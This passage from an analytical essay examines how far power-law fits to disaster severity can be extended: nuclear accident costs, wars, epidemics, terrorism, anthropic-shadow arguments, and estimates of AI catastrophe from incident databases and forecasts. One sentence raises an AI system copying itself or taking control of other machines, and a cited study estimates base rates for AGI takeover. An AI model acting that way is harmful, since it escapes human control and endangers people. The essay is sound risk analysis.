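| $1.66 trillion | $4.0 billion | $5.4 billion |
| $16.6 trillion | $11.3 billion | $20.5 billion |
| No limit | infinite | infinite |

The mean is finite in the first three rows, but it depends mostly on a limit that nobody has observed. Wheatley and colleagues found no sign of costs clustering near a maximum. They suggest an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars. Insurers avoid the problem by capping their liability, which leaves losses above the cap to governments.

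*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) argues that models with an infinite mean, which assume no upper limit, are worth using even for losses that are ultimately bounded, because they often fit the data better. This is reasonable within the range of the data, but far beyond that range the models give absurd results.

The nuclear cost curve is an example. Wheatley and colleagues do not make the following calculation, but it uses only their figures. With 388 reactors and 0.003 accidents per reactor-year, there are 1.16 accidents above $20 million a year. An accident costing $100 trillion would be 5 million times as large as the threshold, so the expected number per year is

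1.16 × 5,000,000^(−0.55) = 0.00024,

or one about every 4,000 years. But $100 trillion is more than the whole world economy produced in 2013, and no reactor accident could plausibly cost that much. The power law must therefore fail somewhere within a factor of about 600 above Fukushima, even though it fits the accidents up to Fukushima well.

### A hard cut-off

The simplest remedy is to choose a limit H and cut the power law off there:

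P(X ≥ x) = [(x/u)^(−α) − (H/u)^(−α)] / [1 − (H/u)^(−α)].

This assumes that the analyst knows H from some other source and that the power law holds all the way up to it. A cut-off of this kind mainly affects the probabilities of losses close to the limit. If nuclear accidents could cost at most $50 trillion, the chance that an accident is at least as costly as Fukushima would fall only from 0.70% to 0.67%, but the chance of one costing at least $25 trillion would fall by two-thirds.

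Seismologists have long used such a cut-off for earthquakes. *New Approach to the Characterization of Mmax and of the Tail*, by Pisarenko, Sornette and colleagues, gives reasons to distrust it. The Earth is finite, so there must be a largest possible earthquake, but it is hard to explain why one magnitude is possible and a very slightly larger one is not. It is also unclear whether "largest possible" refers to the last 200 years or to the Earth's whole history.

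A common alternative is to multiply the power law by an exponential factor, so that above a certain size the frequency of earthquakes falls faster with size but never reaches zero. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but the analyst must assume the shape of the decline and use very few earthquakes to estimate where it begins.

### Estimating the limit from the data

In principle, fitting a generalized Pareto distribution is enough to find the limit, since a negative shape parameter implies one. This assumes that the threshold is high enough for the theory to apply and the largest recorded events are close enough to the limit to reveal it.

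Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, found what looked like a very clear limit on the size of data breaches. They studied 619 thefts or leaks of more than 50,000 personal records between 2007 and 2015. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the logarithms of the 50 largest and got a clearly negative shape parameter, which implies a maximum size, estimated at about 200 million records. A power law with a maximum also fitted the 619 breaches far better than one without (p ≈ 0.0000001). They expected the maximum to grow by half over the following five years, as organizations stored more data.

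In 2017, however, Yahoo disclosed that a breach in 2013 had affected all 3 billion of its user accounts, 15 times the estimated maximum. The largest *reported* breaches had stopped at around 200 million, but much larger collections of data already existed.

Earthquake data are better, but the estimated limit still depends heavily on how the data are divided. Pisarenko and colleagues split a record of 3,975 earthquakes since 1977 into equal periods and fitted a bounded distribution to the largest earthquake in each. The estimated limit was magnitude 14.5 with 12-day periods and 8.86 with 200-day periods. An earthquake of magnitude 14.5 would release about 300 million times as much energy as one of 8.86. About a week after the record ended on December 18, 2004, an earthquake of magnitude 9.0, which is above the lower estimate, struck off Sumatra.

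With a refined method and two more years of data, they estimated that the limit was probably between 9.3 and 10.3. They still advise against using the estimated limit in practice. The estimated probability of exceeding a high but realistic magnitude, such as 8, is much more stable.

### Cirillo and Taleb's transformation

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, take the limit from outside the data, as with a hard cut-off, but they do not cut the curve. They studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that killed more than 3,000 people, and scaled the death tolls to today's population. The fitted tail index was about 0.63, which would make the mean infinite. Since a war cannot kill more people than exist, they set H to the world population, then 7.2 billion, and transformed each death toll y into

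z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)),

where L is the lowest toll included. The transformation hardly changes small tolls but stretches large ones without limit. A war that killed 1% of humanity stays at almost exactly 1%. The worst in the record, the Three Kingdoms wars in third-century China, moves from 19% to 21%. A war that killed 99% would move to about 460%, and one that killed everyone would move to infinity. The transformed tolls have no upper limit, so one can fit an ordinary heavy-tailed distribution to them and then convert the result back.

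For wars that killed more than 145,000 people, this gives a mean of 37 million deaths, about twice the average in the record. Their published parameters give about 30 million instead. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, they report a mean of 20 million deaths, compared with 14 million in the record, but their published parameters imply about 57 million.

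The method assumes that the tail stays heavy until deaths approach the entire human population. Cirillo and Taleb showed that the exact population matters little, since raising H to 9 billion increases the mean for wars by only about 10%. But if something stopped wars from killing more than 1 billion people, the mean would fall by about half, and the historical record might look no different. The assumption matters even more for estimates of extinction risk. Under Cirillo and Taleb's fit, a war that passes the threshold has a 1 in 1,400 chance of killing at least 99% of humanity, although no war in the record killed more than 19%.

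Cirillo and Taleb accept that the data cannot reveal a remote limit. They argue that in almost any finite sample, a tail that ends far away looks the same as one that never ends, so analysts have to think about the limit before fitting a model. This is a good argument against treating an infinite mean as real, but it applies equally to their own assumption about how the tail behaves below the limit.

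They also depend on the tail being a power law. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a lognormal to the same 72 epidemics. It fit significantly better than a power law, but the two were indistinguishable when the comparison included only the 21 deadliest epidemics. Artificial data from the lognormal also reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. A lognormal has a finite mean even without an upper limit, but a limit is still needed because, with Corral's parameters, about 1 epidemic in 2,800 would kill more people than are alive.

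### Vasco Grilo's fits to war deaths

The choice of distribution can determine whether the estimated probability of extinction is above zero. In *Can a war cause human extinction*, Vasco Grilo used annual combatant deaths in wars from 1816 to 2014, as a share of the world population. Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to the logarithms of the shares in the deadliest 10% of years, and assumed that total deaths were twice combatant deaths. The best power law gave a 0.0122% chance per year that war causes human extinction. The best generalized Pareto distribution had a negative shape parameter and an upper limit below extinction, so it gave a probability of exactly zero.

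Both curves fit the data almost equally well, with an R² of 99.7% for the power law and 99.8% for the generalized Pareto. In all, 102 distributions had an R² of at least 99.7%, and their annual probabilities of extinction ranged from zero to 15.7%. Such high values of R² are weak evidence for any of these distributions because there are so few data. The deadliest 10% of 199 years is only about 20 years, and Grilo measured the fit against a histogram with four or five bars, which a curve with three adjustable parameters can almost always fit closely.

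The fit is also based on very few wars. All 12 years with more than a million combatant deaths fell during the two world wars, so the fitted limit depends heavily on how deadly those wars happened to be. Grilo was challenging an estimate for war by Stephen Clare, who pointed out that successive years of the same war are not independent draws.

Grilo defends the bounded curve with extreme value theory, under which the tail should approach a generalized Pareto distribution, but acknowledges that the theory applies to the death shares, not to their logarithms. Aaron Clauset, whom Grilo consulted, called these calculations "fun" but "not science". Clauset also said that the theory holds only in the limit and that nobody knows how close the war data are to it.

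A second dataset reversed the result. Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction* (2024) used soldier and civilian deaths from 1400 to 2000, corrected for missing records with rough guesses. This time the generalized Pareto gave a 0.035% annual probability of extinction, and the power law gave one that rounded to zero. The limit found in the first dataset is therefore probably not a law of nature, since it should then have reappeared in the second.

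Because the results varied so much, Grilo put more weight on power laws fitted only to the deadliest years. The probabilities fell steadily as the fits used fewer years, to about 1 in 100 billion a year for the 32 deadliest. The curve falls much faster above about 0.1% of the world population, which Grilo considers natural because deaths cannot exceed the population, but that limit is too far above 0.1% to explain the bend. With a tail index of 1, a hard cut-off at the whole population would lower the chance of a year that kills at least 1% of humanity by only about 1% of its value. Something else must limit wars at that scale, or the bend may be partly due to chance. Clauset noted that samples from a true power law often appear to bend downward at the end, where there are few events.

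If something else did limit past wars, it may not limit future ones. Cirillo and Taleb observe that a war in ancient Italy could not have affected people in Australia, but modern weapons and connections allow a war to reach everyone. Grilo replies that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000, and the bend remained. However, nuclear weapons existed for only the last 55 of those years, and nobody used them in war after 1945.

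In the comments on the first post, Ryan Greenblatt suggested applying the same method to deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years. The result would make an impact that kills a billion people look almost impossible. Astronomers can correct that estimate by counting large asteroids directly. Grilo answered that the method suits wars better because the war data include death tolls much closer to extinction.

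Greenblatt also objected to how Grilo combined the curves. Grilo's preferred estimate, 6 in 100 trillion a year, is the median of the 100 best fits. Greenblatt argued that if one cannot tell from the data which curve is right, one should average their probabilities. Giving equal weight to the power law and the generalized Pareto yields an annual probability of 0.006%, half of what the power law alone gives. Grilo worries that a single extreme curve can then determine the answer. In one of Grilo's examples, adding a 34th curve to 33 others raises the average from about 1 in 10 trillion to 6 in a million. That is a good reason to examine the extreme curve closely, but the median can leave out a serious possibility just because most of the curves in a software library happen to exclude it.

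### Limits from physical inventory

The most reliable limits come from working out how much an accident could release and whom it could reach. Engineers know how much water a reservoir holds and can map the area it would flood. They can do the same for the toxic gas in a plant and the radioactive material at a reactor. On an aircraft, the number of seats limits the deaths aboard. For reactors, the limit on the release is clearer than the limit on the cost, which also depends on property values and how much land the authorities evacuate.

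These limits apply to one site at a time, so an analyst has to consider events that strike several sites, such as the tsunami that flooded both Fukushima plants. The limits can also rise as people build larger dams or move closer to existing ones. Even so, no dam, chemical plant or reactor could kill 800 million people. The severity of accidents at such sites may follow a power law over the observed range, but the second premise, that the tail continues to civilization scale, is false for these sites.

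Things that multiply or spread have no fixed inventory to limit the harm they can do. A laboratory may hold only a few grams of a virus, but an outbreak can produce far more, so the amount in storage does not limit the death toll. Malicious software can copy itself to computers its creators have never seen. The potential harm from an AI system that could copy itself or take control of other machines would depend on what it could reach, including weapons and laboratories. Defenses might stop any of these long before they killed a tenth of humanity, but the size of a reservoir or a fuel store provides no evidence about the death toll at which that would happen.

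## Extending the curve to billions of deaths

The second premise, that the tail continues to civilization scale, could still be true for wars and epidemics, unlike for dams and reactors. Several writers have extended a fitted curve that far or further, usually to estimate the chance of human extinction. Their estimates range from about 1 in 1,000 a year for war to 3 in a billion over 50 years for terrorism. The hazards differ, but much of this range comes from assumptions that can't be tested against the data.

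### Wars, earthquakes and the end of the curve

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson collected tail indices that other researchers had published for many kinds of disaster. The indices for deaths were 1.4 for tornadoes and terrorist attacks, 1.35 for floods, 0.58 for hurricanes, 0.41 for wars and earthquakes, and 0.26 for measles and whooping cough.

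When the index α is below 1, larger events account for more of the expected deaths than smaller ones. Events ten times as deadly account, as a group, for 10^(1−α) times as many expected deaths, which for wars is 3.9 times as many. If the curve continues, most of the expected deaths from wars and earthquakes come from events that kill a large fraction of humanity. Hanson concluded that anyone willing to prepare for small events of these kinds should spend far more on the very largest.

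The curve has to end at the world population, and Hanson tried two ways of ending it. Let S be the severity that the power law assigns to a disaster, T the population and D the number of deaths. The hard ending is

D = min(S, T),

so a disaster either leaves many people alive or kills everyone. (The chapter prints "max", which must be a slip.) The soft ending assumes that people differ in their ability to withstand a disaster, for example because of wealth, health or distance:

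1/D = 1/S + 1/T.

The number of survivors is then T²/(S + T), so a disaster with S = T kills half of humanity. Hanson assumed that humanity could not recover with fewer than 100 survivors. With a population of 6.6 billion, S must exceed about 66 million times the population to leave so few.

The annual chance that a war kills everyone is about 1 in 1,000 with the hard ending, while the chance that a war leaves fewer than 100 people is 1 in 500,000 with the soft ending. The war data fit both endings equally well, because no war has come close to either. But for a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the two estimates differ by only 4%, and both imply roughly one such war every 400 years. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people, so estimating the chance of such a war requires extrapolating about tenfold, while estimating the chance of extinction requires extrapolating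 a hundredfold.

The same method gives an absurd result for earthquakes. According to Hanson, earthquake deaths follow a power law with the same slope as war deaths, at a third of the frequency. With the hard ending, these figures imply that an earthquake would kill everyone on Earth about once every 3,000 years, though Hanson does not draw this conclusion. Even the strongest earthquakes destroy buildings in only one region, so the true curve must bend well before that point. Since the power law fits recorded earthquakes but fails at much larger death tolls, a good fit to past wars is weak evidence about wars that would kill billions.

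Hanson acknowledged that the indices apply only within the range of the data, treated the power law as a reference case, and called the analysis "very crude and initial". In a later blog post, *Rah Power Laws*, Hanson switched to the index that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman had estimated for wars, 0.7 ± 0.2. If the old and new curves give the same frequency for wars that kill 70 million people, a war a hundred times as deadly is about a quarter as likely under the new, higher index as under the old one.

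Shalizi objected that in ten of the twelve cases examined, the power law was plausible only with an exponential cutoff, and that the cutoff removes the giant events Hanson worried about. If a cutoff multiplies the density of war deaths by exp(−x/c), where x is the number of deaths and c is 100 million, it lowers the density by only 10% at 10 million deaths but by a factor of 3,000 at 800 million. Hanson added the objection to his post and accepted that it reduces worst-case fears.

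### From a handful of deaths to five billion

Attacks with biological weapons require a much longer extrapolation, because so few have killed anyone. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used what they called "naive power law extrapolation" as part of an argument for spending more on preventing the worst attacks. For terrorism with biological or chemical weapons, they used a tail index of 0.5, a curve that starts at one death, and a rate of one attack a year. The probability that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 70,000. They assumed that a tenth of such attacks would eventually lead to extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

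The deadliest bioterrorist attack that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, killed five people, so their extrapolation covers a factor of a billion. They also combine the rate of all bioterrorism incidents with a severity curve that starts at one death and so describes only deadly attacks. Of the 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014 that they used to set the rate, only the anthrax letters killed anyone. The matching rate is therefore about one every 43 years, which makes the estimate about 40 times smaller. Combining the rate of all dam failures with the severity of fatal ones is the same mistake.

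The extrapolation also changes the measure of severity from casualties to deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention the attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example with more than 1,000 casualties, but nearly all of those people were injured and survived.

Their estimate for war has the opposite problem. They used an index of 0.41, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, with a new war every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would cause the deaths in a tenth of the wars that kill more than 5 billion people, and that a tenth of those wars would end in extinction, which gives an annual extinction probability of 5 in 10 million. But this curve also starts at one death, while lists of wars usually include only those with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Starting the curve at 1,000 multiplies the probability by 1,000^0.41, or 17. The annual chance of a war that kills more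 than 5 billion people then rises from about 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 1,100, close to what Hanson found with the same index.

Besides extrapolating, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a method based on laboratory accidents, which gave an annual extinction risk between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million. This overlaps with the result for war, but it assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance that a pandemic leads to extinction, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". They also cite an informal survey at a 2008 conference, in which the median estimate for extinction from an engineered pandemic was 2% by 2100, more than 100 times the risk from their terrorism curve. They warn that all their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and that historical data can't account for technology that makes biological weapons easier to build.

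Terrorism of all kinds offers far more data, and the blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, used it to show that even good data are not enough for extrapolating to extinction. The dataset has more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the fitted tail index is 1.4. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction within 50 years. titotal rejected this estimate because the trend holds over about three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends it over another seven. Even a very slight downward curve in the line would make the result at least 1,000 times lower.

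The slope also changed during those 50 years, and titotal reports exponents between 1.5 and 3. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the probability by a factor of about 30 billion. Even analyses of similar data disagree. Clauset and Woodard's power law, extended to 8 billion deaths, gives a probability of about 0.4 in a billion over 50 years.

### How errors in the tail index grow

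A hypothetical example, not taken from any of these sources, shows how quickly the error grows. Suppose an accident has killed at least 1,000 people, and a power law holds from there up to the world population of 8 billion. The chance that the accident kills many more people depends on the tail index.

| Tail index α | At least 10,000 deaths | At least 800 million | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
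| 0.8 | 16% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.5 | 3% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The probability of at least 10,000 deaths differs by a factor of 10 between the top and bottom rows, and the probability of 8 billion deaths differs by a factor of 8 million. All four indices are within the range researchers have reported for accidents.

Much of this uncertainty remains when the index is estimated from a single record. With 50 accidents above the threshold and an estimated index of 0.8, the standard error is 0.8/√50, or 0.11, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.02. Sampling error alone therefore puts the probability of 8 billion deaths between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 11 million, a range of about three orders of magnitude.

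Uncertainty about the index makes the probability of extreme death tolls higher than the central estimate of 0.8 implies. This is because lowering the index, which makes the tail heavier, adds more to the probability than raising it by the same amount subtracts. Suppose an analyst thinks the index is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.1. The average index, 0.8, gives a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for 8 billion deaths. An index of 0.5 gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, and an index of 1.1 gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The average of these two probabilities is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, about 60 times the probability at 0.8.

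If the uncertainty in the index is roughly normal, with mean a and standard error s, the average probability is

(x/u)^(−a) · exp(½ s² (ln(x/u))²).

The second factor is the correction for uncertainty, which grows as the curve is extended further. With the 50 accidents, it raises the probability of at least 10,000 deaths by only 3%, but it multiplies the probability of 8 billion deaths by five.

This supports Millett and Snyder-Beattie's claim that uncertainty about a very small risk is not reassuring. But the correction covers only uncertainty about the index. If an analyst gives a 10% chance that the power law continues to 8 billion deaths and a 90% chance that the tail ends earlier, the result has to be divided by ten. The average also depends almost entirely on the heaviest tail the analyst considers, as Grilo worried when discussing averages of fitted curves. In the example with two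 indices, 0.5 accounts for more than 99.9% of the average, so giving it a weight of 5% instead of 50% would lower the answer tenfold. An analyst who also doubts that the record is complete can learn little from fifty accidents about which weight is right.

### When a tail can be extended

One good reason to extend a power law is that the mechanism behind it works the same way at every scale, like the constant chance of escalation in Sornette and colleagues' model. Wars may be the best candidate for having such a mechanism. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the mid-20th century that deadly conflicts of every size, from homicides to wars between states, follow the same statistical pattern. Clauset (2020), in *On the Frequency and Severity of Interstate Wars*, tested this with modern methods and found Richardson's claims largely correct, with a few caveats. Such a wide pattern may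 point to a shared mechanism, but without knowing what produces it, one can't tell whether it would continue through a war that destroys the governments and factories needed to keep fighting.

Hanson's explanation for heavy tails doesn't work the same way at every scale. Modern societies depend on specialized systems, such as electricity, water, food and transport, and a long failure in one can bring down the others. A large shock can therefore cause deaths out of proportion to its direct effects. Hanson saw a possible sign of this in earthquakes, whose tail index is 1 for energy but 0.41 for deaths.

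In the chapter's example, social collapse adds few deaths to a small disaster but kills 49 of every 50 people who survive the direct effects of a near-extinction event. Hanson calls the line for direct deaths speculative, and he placed it so that the total, including deaths from collapse, stays on the power law. If collapse becomes deadlier with scale, there is no particular reason for the total to follow the power law, and it could just as well rise above it.

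The other good reason to extend the curve is independent data near the target size. Astronomers' counts of large asteroids are the clearest example, although estimates of deaths from impacts are still uncertain. As titotal points out, nobody has reliable data on whether humanity would manage to deflect an asteroid.

The closest equivalent for catastrophes in human history is *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. Eight famines, five wars and four epidemics each killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. Eleven of these 17 events happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

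Among events of this size, frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the share of humanity killed, which corresponds to a tail index of 1. Steinhardt therefore estimated a 0.2% annual rate, or one event in five centuries, for catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity. This extends the curve only tenfold from the 1% threshold. If the estimate is based on the 11 events since 1500, the standard error of the index is about 0.3, and the rate lies between 0.1% and 0.4% a year. This factor-of-two error is very small compared with the errors in the other extrapolations.

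We can also check Hanson's war curve against this estimate. His curve implies that a war kills a tenth of humanity about once every 400 years. Wars make up 5 of the 17 catastrophes, so Steinhardt's rate suggests that such a war happens about once every 1,700 years.

Steinhardt gives several reasons for caution. Many historical death tolls involve guesswork. Events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity occurred at a rate of 8% a year, but the power law predicts 20%. The lists may be missing smaller events, or the true distribution may be lognormal, in which case the largest events would also be less likely than the power law predicts. The rate of catastrophes may also have changed. The lists show a peak between 1850 and 1950, which Steinhardt suspects is partly due to better records, and very few events since about 1960. There were nine major famines in the first half of the 20th century and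 one in the second.

This is the best evidence for the second premise, but it does not come from accidents. Steinhardt also looked at technological disasters, but their death tolls were much smaller and none made the list. Past industrial accidents killed fewer people because an event needs either to start on a global scale, as a change in climate does, or to have some way of reaching one, such as a pathogen's ability to copy itself or an army's ability to coordinate.

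### Extinctions that nobody could have recorded

An extinction can never appear in a historical record, because nobody would be left to write it down. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. They consider a catastrophe with probability P in some period, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, and a probability Q that humanity survives it. Among the histories in which people are still around to look back, the share with a catastrophe is

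PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the share is 1 in 11. People who took this share as the probability of a catastrophe would underestimate the true probability by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history provides no evidence about the frequency of events that would certainly cause extinction.

They apply the argument mainly to natural hazards known from their traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. If a 100-kilometer asteroid had hit Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater, however often such asteroids strike planets. Evidence from beyond Earth is less affected by this problem, which is another advantage of counting asteroids in space.

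Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the observed frequency is a fair guide after all. Suppose that life on a planet has survived n periods with k eruptions, and that each eruption had a known probability Q of sparing it. The probability of this history is proportional to

P^k · (1 − P)^(n−k) · Q^k.

The factor Q^k does not contain P, so it does not affect which value of P fits best. That value is k/n, the observed frequency, as it would be for a series of coin tosses.

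For example, suppose people find traces of 10 eruptions in 110 periods, or 1 in 11. Survivors would typically see this frequency if P were 0.5 and Q were 0.1, but with those values there would almost certainly be no survivors after 110 periods. The whole history, including their survival, is more than a billion billion times as probable with P = 1/11 as with P = 0.5. Thomas argues that Ćirković and colleagues considered what survivors would see but neglected the evidence that their survival provides. An observer on Mars, whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes, would see the same history and should draw the same conclusion.

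Thomas acknowledges that the argument depends on contested views about how people should reason about their place among all observers. Others have reached the same conclusion in different ways. The blog post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* uses the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were randomly drawn from everyone who exists. It compares two equally likely kinds of world, one with a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear extinction in the Cold War and one with a 90% chance. Someone alive afterward should give odds of 90 to 1 that they live in the safer kind. Another post, *Against anthropic shadow*, concludes that simply counting past catastrophes is probably fine, but acknowledges a high chance of having missed something.

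The dispute affects whether humanity's survival can serve as a check on severity curves. At a constant annual extinction risk μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this formula to set an upper bound on the risk from natural causes. Humanity has existed for about 200,000 years, and at a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. If an earthquake large enough to kill everyone struck once every 3,000 years on average, as Hanson's figures imply, the chance would be practically zero. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that observer selection could bias the bound, since a species may need a long time before it can study its own past. Thomas argues that the bound needs no correction. It doesn't cover war or technology, because people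 have had nuclear weapons and similar means of destruction for less than a century.

Physicists have faced the same problem with particle colliders. A well-known safety argument is that cosmic rays have struck Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years at higher energies than any collider reaches, without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed Earth's destruction.

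Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to avoid this objection by using Earth's formation date. If catastrophes that sterilize planets were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 95% confidence that such catastrophes are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, argues that Earth's formation date is not evidence about the rate of catastrophes in general. Thomas thinks that using the formation date was unnecessary, since survival alone gives a longer interval of 4.5 billion years at the same confidence.

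Observer selection matters very little for accident records, even if Ćirković and colleagues are right. For rare events, their correction factor is approximately 1/Q, where Q is the probability that humanity survives the event. Past dam failures, explosions and reactor accidents had practically no chance of killing everyone, so Q was almost exactly 1. An accident that killed a tenth of humanity would have left billions of people to record it, so the absence of any such accident is ordinary evidence that the technologies used so far rarely or never cause one.

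## Tail estimates made for AI catastrophes

AI systems have caused few recorded deaths, so there is little data for extending a severity curve from AI accidents to human extinction. A few people have tried to do this, while others have used forecasts, expert scenarios or distributions from other technologies instead of AI accident data.

### Deaths in the AI Incident Database

The most direct attempt is Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which looks for base rates for catastrophes from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Freitas-Groff used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, to estimate how many people each severe incident had harmed, then fitted several distributions and calculated the chance that a single incident would kill 8 billion people. Separate fits to yearly totals gave an annual chance.

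| People counted | Lognormal, per incident | Pareto, per incident | Pareto, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed directly | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Killed directly or indirectly | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Killed or repressed | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The normal distribution gave zero in every case, so whether the estimate is above zero depends on the choice of curve, as in Grilo's fits to war deaths. The highest estimates extend a curve that includes people whom AI systems helped to repress, so they aren't strictly estimates of deaths.

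The two Pareto columns are inconsistent. With a tail this heavy, a year's total would almost never reach 8 billion unless a single incident did, so the annual chance should roughly equal the chance per incident times the number of incidents a year. Dividing the annual chance by the chance per incident gives 4,800 incidents a year in the first row, 140 in the second and 8 in the third. But the number should rise from row to row, because each row uses a broader definition of harm, which can only add incidents. Freitas-Groff noticed a similar anomaly, in which the annual chance exceeded the chance for all AI companies since 1982, and attributed it to a fluke of the fit.

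The main problem is the lack of data. By Freitas-Groff's count, at most a few dozen AI incidents had killed anyone, and the most reasonable count was below ten. If the Pareto curve for direct deaths starts at one death, its tail index (α) is 0.84. With ten incidents, the standard error would be 0.27. Lowering the index by one standard error makes the chance that a fatal incident kills 8 billion people 2 in a million, while raising it by the same amount makes the chance 1 in 85 billion.

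None of the fits passed a goodness-of-fit test, and Freitas-Groff called the exercise uninformative about extinction. Even a valid curve would probably be too low for future systems, which will be more powerful. (The summary also gives 0.104% as the highest chance over fifty years, but that is the figure for ten years. At 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ a year, the chance over fifty years is 0.52%.)

### Newer incident data

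The database has grown quickly since then. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents from May to July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. If accidents grew at that rate for ten years, they would become 58 times as frequent, and the expected number of catastrophes would rise by the same factor even if the severity curve didn't change. But part of the growth in reports must come from wider use of AI and more press attention, so the reports alone don't give the accident rate.

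Recent studies cover more incidents, but they have not improved the curve for deaths because they measure severity in other ways. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents by type of risk and rates the severity of the harm (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses the tracker's ratings for 1,498 incidents, which cover ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy. The ratings are ordinal, meaning a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so nobody can calculate a tail index from them.

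Most of the recorded incidents are also minor. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examines 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles. Of these, 96% are rated negligible or minor in severity, which leaves three for estimating a tail.

*RiskNet* (2026) fits a power law to a much larger record, 54,386 incidents drawn from 264,776 news reports, but it measures the size of an incident by the number of reports about it. The fitted exponent of 2.53 therefore describes the distribution of press coverage rather than harm, and a chatbot's embarrassing remark may attract more articles than a fatal accident at a factory.

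*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) measures the severity of mistakes in the answers of 21 language models. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a power law with a cutoff for 4, and a plain exponential for 4. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal fitted best for any model. The severity scale has only eight levels above zero, so the study can't show what happens beyond the top level. A severe mistake in an answer also doesn't necessarily harm anyone.

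### Extending forecasts of small disasters

Past accidents are scarce, so Grilo used forecasts of future ones from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Grilo fitted a power law to predictions about small AI disasters and extended it to larger ones, which gave a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes human extinction before 2100.

A tail index can be calculated from the forecasts on two Metaculus questions. On *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, 136 forecasters gave an 80% chance of an event that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. On a companion question, with thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, the forecast was 25%. Under the Poisson formula, these probabilities correspond to 1.61 and 0.29 expected events. Raising the death threshold tenfold therefore reduces the expected number of events by a factor of 5.6,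 which gives a tail index of 0.75.

Extending this line from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion gives a chance of about 2 in a million before 2032. If the forecasts cover about seven years and the rate stays constant, the chance before 2100 is 0.002%, half Grilo's figure.

But either deaths or damage can satisfy these questions, and the forecasters may have had damage in mind. The second threshold is 10 times the first in deaths but 200 times in dollars, so the tail index measured in dollars is only 0.32. If each death counts as $10 million, as in the first question's thresholds, the chance of a loss equivalent to 8 billion deaths before 2032 is 0.4%, about 2,000 times the estimate based on deaths from the same two forecasts.

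The data for this estimate are opinions, and everything else is an assumption, including the power law, the constant rate and the unit of harm. The questions also exclude deliberate misuse, so the estimate would not cover an attack with a biological weapon that people made using AI.

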